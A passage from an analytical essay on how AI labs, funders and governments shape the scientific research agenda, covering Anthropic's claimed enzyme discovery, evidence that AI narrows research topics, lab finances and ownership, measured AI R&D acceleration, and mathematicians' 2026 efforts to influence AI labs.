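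Neither study examined whether scientists felt free to do without AI. A 2025 survey of researchers worldwide, cited in Issues in Science and Technology (2026), found that 58% used AI tools in their work, up from 37% a year earlier. Only 22% of the American respondents thought the tools would improve the quality of their work. Some of the others may simply have wanted to save time. But individual scientists also face competitive pressure, because in a career system that rewards speed and volume, those who refuse a faster tool risk falling behind colleagues who use it.

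Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) uses a third collection of company records, from 207,000 research sessions with Claude. Independent evidence from inside workplaces is scarce. The best-known example is a study of AI's effects on research that Aidan Toner-Rodgers of MIT posted in November 2024. Six months later, the university announced that it had no confidence in the data, according to an editor's note in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025).

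### Who guided 950 agents to an enzyme

Unlike averages, a single project can show who made which decision. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI agents had found an unusual enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. It contains a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, next to a row of regularly repeated DNA. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits the discovery to Claude, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

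*人类仅给出高层检索方向，AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (张, 2026) retells the company's account, which begins with one prompt asking Claude to look for interesting new reverse transcriptases. About 950 agents worked in parallel for 21 hours and narrowed nearly 200,000 enzymes to about 3,500 candidates, then to 20. One agent noticed the repeats while reading the raw DNA beside an odd enzyme. It compared them with known families, searched the literature and submitted the system for human review. Human scientists then did the laboratory work and confirmed that the virus produces a set of short RNAs from the repeats.

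In their technical account, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues cite transcripts of the agents' sessions as evidence that Claude recognised the repeats by examining the DNA directly. They also write that they chose reverse transcriptases as a test case, so people picked the enzyme family before any agent started work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) compares Anthropic's documents and finds that, after a search "without human intervention", Yoon and colleagues also directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Anthropic's announcement had limited its scientists' part to the initial prompt and the laboratory work.

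Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed the claim of discovery. He said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published this, but it had shared unpublished findings with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre asked whether Anthropic had trained later models on those conversations. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reported that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

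Several records could show which of these accounts is right. The full text of the first prompt, including background instructions and any reference material, would show how much guidance the agents received on what to look for. Records of earlier runs would show whether this was Anthropic's first attempt or the best of many, since choosing which run to announce is also a form of guidance. Time-stamped messages from the human reviewers would show when they first became interested in the repeats and what they did with the other 19 finalists.

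The training question needs different evidence. An auditor could search the training data for the team's unpublished text, such as "jumbotrons", its nickname for the enzymes, and check who had opened the team's conversations. Anthropic could also repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre's team shared its findings. If that model reported the repeats about as often, the conversations would probably not explain the discovery. Anthropic holds nearly all of this evidence. Scientists can do little to check what happens to unpublished ideas after entering them into a company's AI service. Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026) summarises a *Science* article on this subject.

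For the replacement test, whether Claude learned of the enzymes from Mestre's team during training matters more than who gets credit. If it did, there was only one discovery, and the near tie is no evidence that either group was replaceable. If Anthropic's search was independent, two groups were close to publishing the same finding, and neither group's choices would have changed the date by much.

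Even by the company's account, people decided to study biology, build a laboratory and search this family of enzymes, while an agent decided which oddity in the DNA was worth reporting. Some biologists consider that choice the easy part. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, cites a widely shared post by one biologist who argued that the real discovery is working out what such a system does. The search took 21 hours, and as of early October nobody knew what the system did.

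### Fewer topics in the publication record

The most direct evidence on the research agenda comes from published papers. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) covers 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. The researchers trained a language model to identify research that used AI from a paper's title and abstract. Compared with human experts' classifications, the model's scored 0.875 on a scale where 1 means no missed papers and no false alarms.

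To measure breadth, they used another language model to represent each paper as a point in a space of several hundred dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then drew equal-sized random samples of AI papers and conventional papers and compared how widely the points in each sample spread. The sizes had to match because there are far more conventional papers, and a larger sample tends to spread more widely whatever its subjects.

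Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But the AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than the conventional ones. Papers that built on the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less than papers that built on the same conventional paper. Hao and colleagues conclude that AI-assisted work moves towards areas rich in data and tends to automate established fields instead of opening new ones.

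The 4.63% is a difference between two groups of papers and does not measure a loss of topics across science, because AI papers were a small minority and other scientists continued to work on the topics they left out. Science as a whole would lose breadth if most scientists adopted AI and worked within its narrower range. Even if scientists as a group would prefer more variety, each has a strong reason to adopt AI, because the gain in output is much larger than the loss of breadth.

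### Free choices that add up to a drift

The publication record does not contradict OpenAI's finding that scientists mostly bring their own questions. In a hypothetical field, 1,000 scientists work on 50 topics, with 20 scientists on each topic, and every scientist publishes one paper a year. AI triples a scientist's output on the ten topics that have plenty of data and does not change output on the other forty.

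| | Papers on the ten data-rich topics | Papers on the other forty | Share on data-rich topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| With AI, nobody changes topic | 600 | 800 | 43% |
| With AI, a quarter of the other scientists move to data-rich topics | 1,200 | 600 | 67% |

In the second row, data-rich topics account for a larger share of the literature, although every scientist is working on the same question as before. In the third row, 200 scientists have switched topics, each for a sensible reason and without being told to, and two thirds of the papers now concern a fifth of the topics. A survey would still find that all 1,000 scientists chose their own questions, and 800 could truthfully say that AI had not changed their topic.

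No single scientist in this field could have prevented the drift by refusing to change topics, since that would have removed only three papers from 1,200. A funding agency might prevent it by doubling grants for the other forty topics, and a lab might do so by building AI for data-poor problems. Surveys of individual control therefore cannot show whether the tool model or the process model is correct.

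### Other explanations for the narrowing

Scientists who use AI may have worked in narrower fields to begin with. Hao and colleagues therefore made the same comparison within disciplines, and found the contraction in all six they studied and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Differences between fields therefore cannot explain most of the contraction. Differences within a subfield still might, because a chemist who already had a large dataset had more reason to adopt AI than a colleague without one.

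The figures for papers and careers are more exposed to this kind of selection. Ambitious scientists in well-funded groups probably adopt new methods early, and they would have published more than average even without AI. The factor of 3.02 is therefore a ratio between two different groups of scientists, and an average scientist who takes up AI should not expect to triple their output.

Part of the narrowing could also come from how the study measured it. AI papers share a vocabulary of networks, training and prediction, and a language model may place two papers closer together because they use the same method, even if one is about rocks and the other about tumours. The classifier also finds AI only where a title or abstract reveals it. A scientist who asked ChatGPT for a research question and then ran an ordinary experiment would count as conventional. As this practice spreads, the comparison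 group contains more hidden AI use.

Most of the record also predates general-purpose assistants, and the results might differ for them. According to sciencenews.dk's *Using AI gives researchers a career boost*, Fengli Xu, who co-wrote the study, likes to ask audiences whether AlphaFold would help with their research. Few people raise their hands, but 80 to 90% do when he offers them a junior doctoral student instead. An AI that resembles a doctoral student could help with topics that have little data, so it might pull scientists towards data-rich topics less strongly than AlphaFold does. In Gans's model, too, better AI can make research more adventurous after an initial narrowing.

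There is some evidence for this. In *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) studied papers on three preprint servers, where scientists post work before peer review. Scientists who began to write with language models posted more papers, as in the *Nature* study, but they also drew on more varied earlier literature. The two results can both be right, because scientists can read more widely without choosing more varied questions. Bik's worry about popular topics would apply even to a general assistant, because thousands of scientists may ask the same model for ideas and get similar answers.

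OpenAI's lottery offers a better test than any of these comparisons. If chance decided which eligible applicants got access first, the winners and losers should have had similar topics, funding and ambition beforehand. Researchers could compare the spread of their papers a few years later. Some losers will have bought access or received it in a later round, which would understate the difference, but a clear narrowing among the winners would be hard to explain by selection.

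### Industry's influence on the choice of topics

Companies can also affect the agenda directly, by deciding what their own researchers study. The evidence is best for research on AI itself. In *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023), Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson traced how companies came to dominate the field. About 70% of new AI PhD graduates in North America went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, and the share of leading conference papers with an industry author rose from 22% to 38% between 2000 and 2020. Ahmed and colleagues feared that universities would soon lack the means to pursue alternatives that companies had no commercial reason to explore.

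Their figures measure capacity more than choice of topic. *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020), by Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos, examined topics and found that companies' AI research was less varied than universities' research and concentrated on deep learning, which needs large amounts of data and computing. Companies did less work on other methods, on AI's social consequences and on applications such as health. Mateos-Garcia later joined Google DeepMind and co-led the 2026 survey with Codreanu and Imas. Thompson was among its authors.

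A more recent comparison suggests that the difference in topics has continued. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Ilan Strauss and colleagues examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five leading companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly focused on pre-release work such as testing and alignment, and gave less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. The process model predicts this kind of convergence between companies with different leaders. But the companies may also have converged simply because they can study their models before release, which outsiders mostly cannot do.

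In the rest of science, companies have less control over topics and more over tools. Mohammad Hosseini of Northwestern University argued in Newsday that science does not need autonomous AI and developers should instead build systems that check and strengthen human work. He expects AI developers and owners of AI infrastructure to benefit most from autonomous tools. Scientists can decline to use these tools, but they cannot make companies build the kind Hosseini recommends.

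Governments can choose topics on a larger scale. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, announced in late 2025, aims to double scientific productivity within ten years by using AI agents throughout the research cycle in the national laboratories. Jeannot (2026) argues in *The Industrialization of Research* that national security and industrial competition, rather than the scientific community, determine its priorities. The mission's fields include energy, materials, biotechnology and nuclear security. A different administration could change that list within a year, which no laboratory director could do, but it would still face the rivalry with China that Jeannot considers the reason for the programme.

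## Spending and ownership

The Genesis Mission is small beside what companies spend. According to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, for a total of as much as $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. The Next Web, citing a Bloomberg count, reports that by late October these four companies and Oracle had also committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, though this includes leases of up to thirty years and some items unrelated to AI.

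These companies differ in who controls them. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, and Google's two founders hold most of the votes at Alphabet, while nobody comes close to a majority at Amazon or Microsoft. If the pace of investment depended on the people in charge, founders with secure control might have spent differently from managers who answer to shareholders. Yet all four companies have raised their spending steeply. This similarity favours the process model, although the four boards could also have independently made the same forecast of demand.

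Anthropic is a harder test. Its founders set it up with safety as a stated aim and still control it. Its share sale in November 2026 required it to publish its accounts.

### What Anthropic earns and owes

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company still made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. The company mainly blamed computing bought under short-term contracts, which costs significantly more than under its multi-year deals. Its costs also included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit.

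Most of Anthropic's computing goes into building future models. In the first half of the year it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and $2.4 billion on computing to serve its customers, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. The research computing alone took about 60% of revenue. This is the reinvestment that the feedback-loop equation assumes.

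In a filing of 2 November, Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About half falls due by the end of 2030 and most of the rest between 2031 and 2045 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026). Some of the long contracts are "take-or-pay", meaning that Anthropic has to pay for the capacity even if it doesn't use it.

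A hypothetical lab can rent computers for $100 million a month with no commitment, or for $70 million a month under a five-year take-or-pay contract. If it stops research for six months, it saves $600 million under the first arrangement and nothing under the second. The long contract makes research cheaper but removes the saving from slowing down. A director who wants to pause then has to explain to colleagues why computers the lab must pay for anyway should sit unused.

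Many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, so the company has fixed costs but uncertain income. It told investors in its share sale prospectus, which Kahn quotes, that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

About $213.8 billion of the total is in contracts that Anthropic can terminate or that depend on conditions still to be met. Either side can end Anthropic's computing contract with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, according to the investment research firm PitchBook (2026). But the research group Epoch AI describes deals in which two suppliers, Google and the chip company Broadcom, agreed to absorb part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying. Google, which trains rival models, would therefore lose money if Anthropic slowed down so much that it could not pay its bills.

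A defender of the tool model can fairly say that Anthropic's managers limited their own options by signing these contracts. If so, they made the important choice when they signed. A manager who had refused would have left the capacity to a rival.

### Who holds the votes

Investors who bought shares in Anthropic's IPO got very little control over the company. Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, reports that the IPO raised $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that Anthropic has five classes of common stock and offered the public only one. A single share of another class carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and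 the six other co-founders hold that share through a company called Founder LLC, according to Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing those votes.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) suggests that this arrangement could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns, but also notes how much authority it gives to a small group. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders lose their special vote once fewer than three of them have remained in Founder LLC for 90 days.

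On paper, this is close to what the tool model requires. Seven identifiable people can set the company's course, and investors cannot remove them.

Since a reorganisation in October 2025, OpenAI's business has belonged to OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints those directors and can replace them. At the time of the reorganisation, the foundation owned about 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. PitchBook reports that OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to sell shares to the public. Such a sale would reduce those percentages but would not necessarily end the foundation's power over the board.

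Legal control of an AI lab does not always bring practical control. In November 2023, the directors of OpenAI's non-profit, whom no investor could dismiss, removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. The directors had the legal right to replace him but could not run the lab without its staff. Many of those employees were about to sell shares at a high valuation, so they had a financial reason to want him back, though probably not the only reason.

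### What a six-month halt would cost

Suppose that Anthropic's founders, trustees and staff all agreed to stop research for six months. About $69.8 billion of the company's commitments fall due in the year from 1 October 2026. If the payments are evenly spread, the company would owe about $35 billion during the halt. Suppose salaries and all other expenses cost another $6 billion. At the third quarter's rate, revenue would be $34 billion.

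| Six months, in billions of dollars | Revenue | Computing | Other costs | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research stops, revenue holds steady | 34 | −35 | −6 | −7 |
| Research stops, revenue falls steadily to half its present rate | 25.5 | −35 | −6 | −15.5 |
| Research and sales both stop | 0 | −35 | −6 | −41 |

Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit on 30 September. The share sale brought this to roughly $228 billion, not counting any spending since then. Even a complete shutdown would use less than a fifth of that, if lenders did not withdraw the credit. The losses in the table may also be overstated, because the company could let some expensive short-term contracts lapse during a halt.

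The first row would be the same if research had continued and sales had stayed flat, since the company owes the $35 billion either way. A halt puts growth at risk. If revenue would otherwise have grown by 20% a quarter, less than half its recent rate, Anthropic would have taken in about $45 billion during those six months. Stopping research would then cost it up to $11 billion in sales, depending on how many new customers its existing models still attracted.

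The larger danger comes after September 2027, when the commitments due by the end of 2030 average at least $116 billion a year, unless Anthropic cancels some of them. Its present revenue is about $68 billion a year. If half its customers left during the halt and never returned, its revenue would fall about $82 billion a year short of its computing commitments alone. Investors also expect growth. PitchBook estimated that an earlier valuation of $965 billion already required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, and buyers in November paid a price that valued the company about 50% higher.

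Anthropic's founders could therefore afford to stop for six months, but they probably could not afford to lose their place in the market. Whether they would lose it depends mostly on what the other labs did. If all the labs stopped together, customers would have nowhere better to go, and the halt would cost each lab little more than the expense of its idle computers. A lab that stopped alone would risk losing customers to any competitor that released a much better model in the meantime.

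Anthropic's prospectus fits this reasoning. Mowshowitz reads the company as willing to host outside evaluators unilaterally, but to take further steps to slow frontier development only if the whole industry does. It also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to "close the loop", meaning have AI improve AI. Companies list every danger they can think of in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of what the founders believe, though better evidence of what they have led investors to expect.

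### How much AI speeds up the labs' own research

A lab that halted would also lose progress, and it would lose more if AI is already speeding up its research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company's staff added to its software, and that in the second quarter the typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

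Eight times the code does not mean eight times the research, because researchers also read, discuss, plan and wait for experiments. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, proposed a way to convert one figure into the other. Its formula for a researcher's total speed-up is

U = [β · g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

where β is the share of time that the researcher spent on coding before AI, g is how much faster AI makes an hour of coding, and σ measures how easily extra code can stand in for other work. Nobody observes g directly, so METR works it out from the growth in code.

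As σ approaches 1, the growth in code equals g and the speed-up is 8^β. A researcher who used to spend a third of the time coding becomes twice as productive, and one who spent half becomes 2.8 times as productive. Both results assume that a line of code is worth as much as before. If Claude writes longer programs for the same job, the real gain is smaller.

In November, METR published a more direct estimate, this time with access to internal evidence from Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's AI is improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the earlier period is March 2024 to October 2025, and the rate of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index has roughly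 doubled since then. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

Faster progress could have other causes, such as more computers or more staff. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this to a speed-up of about 1.7 times (2^0.8) from AI alone. That figure is less secure than it looks because the 80% is a judgement, although the doubling rests on measured progress.

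Lifland and colleagues now expect that in 2027 a lab will probably have AI researchers good enough to replace its entire human research staff, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares METR's findings with a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The threshold is met when capabilities advance, plausibly because of AI, at twice their best sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic already has.

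If METR is right, six months of research at Anthropic now produce about as much progress as a year did before October 2025. A lab that stopped alone would fall behind by that much if its rivals had sped up equally. The acceleration does not by itself favour the process model, since AI can speed up research and still be a tool, but it does put a lab that decides not to use AI at a greater disadvantage.

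Outsiders cannot check much of this estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep out confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Competitive pressure thus determined much of what the public could read. Yet Anthropic also gave METR access and let it disclose that material had been redacted and how far its findings depended on that material, which a company that cared only about rivalry would have had little reason to do.

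### Why companies pay for pure mathematics

Businesses pay Anthropic for help with programming and accounting, but hardly anyone pays for theorems. Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University who co-wrote the Leiden Declaration, thinks AI labs' mathematical work is really aimed at investors. In AFP's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities*, he describes a fight to the death between the main labs, each of which uses mathematics to attract the money it needs to survive. The Leiden Declaration adds that companies misleadingly treat success at particular mathematical tasks as a measure of how well their models reason in general.

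Mathematics has practical uses inside an AI lab. An unsolved problem makes a good test because a computer can check a proof without an expert, and no model can pass by remembering the answer. Problems with checkable answers are also useful for training. A famous result may help a lab recruit talented mathematicians, and some people at the labs simply want to know whether a conjecture is true.

None of these motives has to be strong, because the work can be very cheap by a lab's standards. OpenAI estimated that finding its August solutions would have cost about $2,000 in tokens. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent that much on research computing roughly every three seconds. The estimate excludes the cost of training the model, but the labs would have trained their models anyway to sell them. A researcher with access to a model and some spare computing could work on a conjecture without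 persuading anyone that the work would make money.

It is hard to tell from the dates whether the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was released as advertising. Alpöge released it on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. A company that wanted the proof to raise the price of its new shares would have announced it a week earlier. But American law restricts how a company may promote itself while it is selling shares, so lawyers may have preferred to wait, and a high share price remains useful after the sale. The date Claude completed the proof would be more informative than the date of the announcement. If the proof was ready weeks before, somebody decided to hold it back, and the messages about that decision would show why.

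Internal records would also help identify the other motives. A lab that uses conjectures to measure its models is likely to try the same problems on each new version, including obscure ones, count the failures, and lose interest in a set of problems once its models can solve nearly all of them. If the lab wants to recruit, its managers are likely to discuss which results will impress the people they want to hire, and the lab is likely to choose problems from those people's fields. Scientific ambition would be easiest to recognise in work that brings no publicity, such as a long effort to explain an ugly proof or to develop a theory with no famous problem attached.

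Advertising, measurement and recruitment all help a lab compete, so a new director with no interest in mathematics would have reason to continue the work. Work driven by one person's ambition might stop when that person left. Applying the replacement test therefore means seeing which mathematical projects survive a change of leadership at a lab. Until that can be observed, the preference for famous problems fits Harris's explanation best, but it also fits an ambitious mathematician who grew up wanting to solve them.

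### The Genesis Mission and Japan's condition

Public money could fund research that companies have little reason to do. The Genesis Mission, whose partners include Nvidia and OpenAI, connects AI systems and supercomputers across the US Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. Jeannot puts the mission's scale at tens of billions of dollars and says one of its main architects has compared its ambition to the Apollo programme and its urgency to the Manhattan Project.

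Jeannot's main example of a political choice is the absence of climate science from the mission's priorities. He attributes this to an administration that has downgraded climate research and steered the department away from it. A later government could add climate science, but Jeannot argues that the equipment outlasts the politicians who order it, and that research outside the programme will become slower, less visible and harder to fund in the meantime. Private partners are a second influence, because they prefer science that suits their computers and has commercial value.

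Mathematics was also nearly left out. Japan joined the mission "on condition that AI for math be included as a priority area", according to notes from a National Academies meeting quoted in *Who Will Lead Mathematical AI?* (Hofer, 2026). Hofer, an emeritus professor at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, concludes that such priorities are still negotiable, but only by those who take part. He fears that officials who expect AI to do all the mathematics will set the goals first and then invite mathematicians only to check results and maintain databases. He therefore thinks mathematicians who refuse to take part will leave the decisions to companies and agencies.

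If the notes are accurate, a single participant, Japan, changed the agenda of a very large programme, as the tool model predicts. Japan could do so because the United States wanted it as a partner. A mathematical society making the same demand would have had much less to offer in return. Putting a subject on a list of priorities also doesn't settle who chooses the problems within it. Mathematics that serves energy or security research could satisfy Japan's condition without helping a number theorist.

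### Free access and who gains from it

OpenAI's programme for academic researchers gives some influence directly to scientists. At the July launch, OpenAI planned 100,000 free places, starting with 10,000, and it later raised the total to 200,000. Each participant can invite four collaborators from the same institution and gets a year of access roughly equal to a $200-a-month subscription, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). At list price, that access is worth $2,400 per person, or $480 million for 200,000 people, though providing it probably costs OpenAI much less. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026) describes the original programme as part of a $250 million initiative to support science.

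In its announcement, OpenAI promised to speed up scientists' research "while keeping them in control". This is mostly true of individual projects. A biologist with free access can ask about any protein she likes, and may manage an analysis that her grant could not have paid for. People at poorer universities stand to gain the most, if OpenAI selects their institutions.

OpenAI keeps the choices that affect many projects at once. It decides how many places to offer, which models to include, which universities and subjects qualify, and what happens when the free year ends. The eligible fields include biology, physics and mathematics, so a historian with an equally good question may have to pay. The company also learns what scientists want from its products, as it did from the 580,000 messages in its earlier study, and gains users who may persuade their universities to buy subscriptions. If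 many scientists plan their work around what ChatGPT does well, OpenAI's decisions about the next model will influence which questions they choose, much as the operational range does in Gans's model.

A public funder could offer the same help with fewer conditions by giving each scientist a $2,400 credit to spend with any AI provider. Scientists could then switch companies if a model did not suit their questions, and companies would have to compete for their business. This would make it easier for scientists to keep working on questions that their current model handles badly, though it would not let them decide what the labs build, because even $480 million a year is a small fraction of what one lab spends on research.

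## Mathematics in 2026 as a test case

Between June and November 2026, mathematicians tried to influence the AI labs with a declaration, public complaints, formal advice and a call for a boycott. In the same months, the labs published hundreds of results. The dates of these efforts and results are public, so anyone can compare what mathematicians asked for with what the labs did next.

### The Leiden Declaration and the loss of autonomy

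In September 2025 about sixty people, including mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and historians, met in Leiden to discuss the mechanisation of mathematics. Sixteen of them spent the next eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which appeared on 2 June 2026 and has gathered more than 2,600 signatures. By then an internal OpenAI model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a problem about points in the plane. Rodrigo Ochigame, one of the sixteen, said at the launch that such results raised worries about closed access, poor attribution and secrecy over methods. The IMA, a British learned society, reported his remarks in *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*.

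The declaration's most far-reaching warning is about the research agenda. Mathematicians have long decided which questions matter and how to pursue them. The sixteen feared that questions would now take priority because machines could handle them, whatever experts thought of their deeper significance. They also expected shrinking university budgets to push researchers into unequal partnerships with technology companies. Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* describes a related concern that companies may choose questions that show off their models but have limited impact in mathematics.

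The declaration gives two answers, in tension with each other, about who can prevent this. It begins by saying that mathematicians have a choice about whether and how to adopt AI, but later acknowledges that they have "no comparable role in the corporate decision-making" that increasingly affects their subject. Its recommendations mostly concern things mathematicians, universities and governments control. It says researchers should ask whether a small or non-proprietary system would do, even if results take longer. It also says funders should support laboratories that are financially independent of industry, and governments should pay for public computing and regulate the AI companies. It doesn't call for a ban on AI, and nothing in it could have stopped a lab from working on a particular problem.

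The blogger profbachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, objected that these recommendations protect the culture of mathematics more than its values. He thinks attempts to keep a culture unchanged through a large technological shift have usually failed, and that mathematicians would do better to invent new standards for tenure, attribution and the evaluation of machine-made results. This is close to Cowen's position. The criticism is only partly fair, since the declaration asks professional societies to write new rules for publishing and reviewing. But it defends human authorship and the peer-reviewed journal largely in their existing form, and offers little to a young mathematician whose problem a machine has just solved.

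### Complaints about credit in August

Two months later OpenAI released the ten results that its model Astra had found for about $2,000. Within days, some specialists who had read the nearly 250-page paper were angry. Howlett writes in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that two of the most exciting results relied on recent ideas without properly crediting them.

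One of these results improves the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in spaces of a thousand dimensions or more. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University recognised its central argument from his own 2016 paper and accused OpenAI of research misconduct. The other shows that some groups, the algebraic objects that describe symmetry, are not sofic, which means roughly that simpler groups cannot approximate them well. Its key step combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote both, nevertheless called the new argument "creative and at the same time elementary".

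In its announcement, OpenAI had said there had been no progress on the main result of any of the ten problems for at least a decade. It corrected that wording after the complaints.

The critics disagreed about who was to blame. Miller thought the company was overriding earlier work deliberately and systematically. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to attribute the ideas correctly in the paper, and he blamed a publicity operation meant to sound as impressive as possible. If he is right, a mathematician at a frontier lab could include a citation in a paper but could not control the announcement that most people would read.

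Within days, the complaints brought a change in the one thing a company can alter at no cost, but they had no visible effect on the research. OpenAI says it began training a stronger model on 28 August.

### From protest to advice in September

That model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI announced the solution on 8 September. *Ворожнеча OpenAI з математиками загострюється* (Сизов, 2026) reports that on the same day Tristan Buckmaster of New York University complained that OpenAI had pressed him not to name a co-author from Anthropic on the solution of an important problem. He also wondered whether the company had drawn on his work with Codex, its coding assistant, for its own proof.

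Buckmaster's suspicion spread to other mathematicians who had used Codex. According to Сизов, a lab that notices a promising approach can spend tens of millions of dollars to finish ahead of the people who thought of it, which gives those people a reason to keep quiet. Mathematicians normally discuss unfinished work freely. If they stop, competition between labs will have changed how they work, even on problems no lab has touched.

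On 10 September OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship of a mathematical event at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), after researchers there criticised the company. The medallists published their declaration a day later, arguing that companies wanted solutions while mathematicians wanted understanding. By 22 September nearly 8,000 people had endorsed it.

OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. They preferred an independent group, OpenAI agreed, and on 21 September they announced the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group, whose nine members include the Fields Medalists Edward Witten, Timothy Gowers and Martin Hairer. According to its home page, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, members take no payment and have no power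 over any company's decisions. Another member, Melanie Matchett Wood, told The Harvard Crimson that the group would advise any AI company that needed it (*Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards*, 2026).

In its statement *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, OpenAI disclosed that its new model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems, at a pace that surprised the mathematicians on its staff. The group's urgent first task was to advise the company on how to release the solutions, which it had not yet done.

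Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, lists the group's weaknesses. Nine people cannot represent a discipline with strong and varied opinions, the labs are free to ignore them, and the labs' publicity departments will spin whatever the group recommends. He joined anyway, partly because he thought mathematicians who refused to explain how to do better could hardly complain about what the labs did next. A refusal would also have let OpenAI portray them as out-of-touch Luddites. Hairer had helped write the medallists' declaration, which called on the companies to address these problems, and he felt it would be hypocritical to refuse the first chance to talk to them.

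None of these reasons depends on the labs complying. In a comment below the post, the mathematician Jérôme Buzzi questioned whether the companies lacked advice. They could easily have hired academics to help them meet academic standards, he wrote, "if they had been interested in the slightest". He thought mathematicians should focus on organising themselves.

### A request to stop

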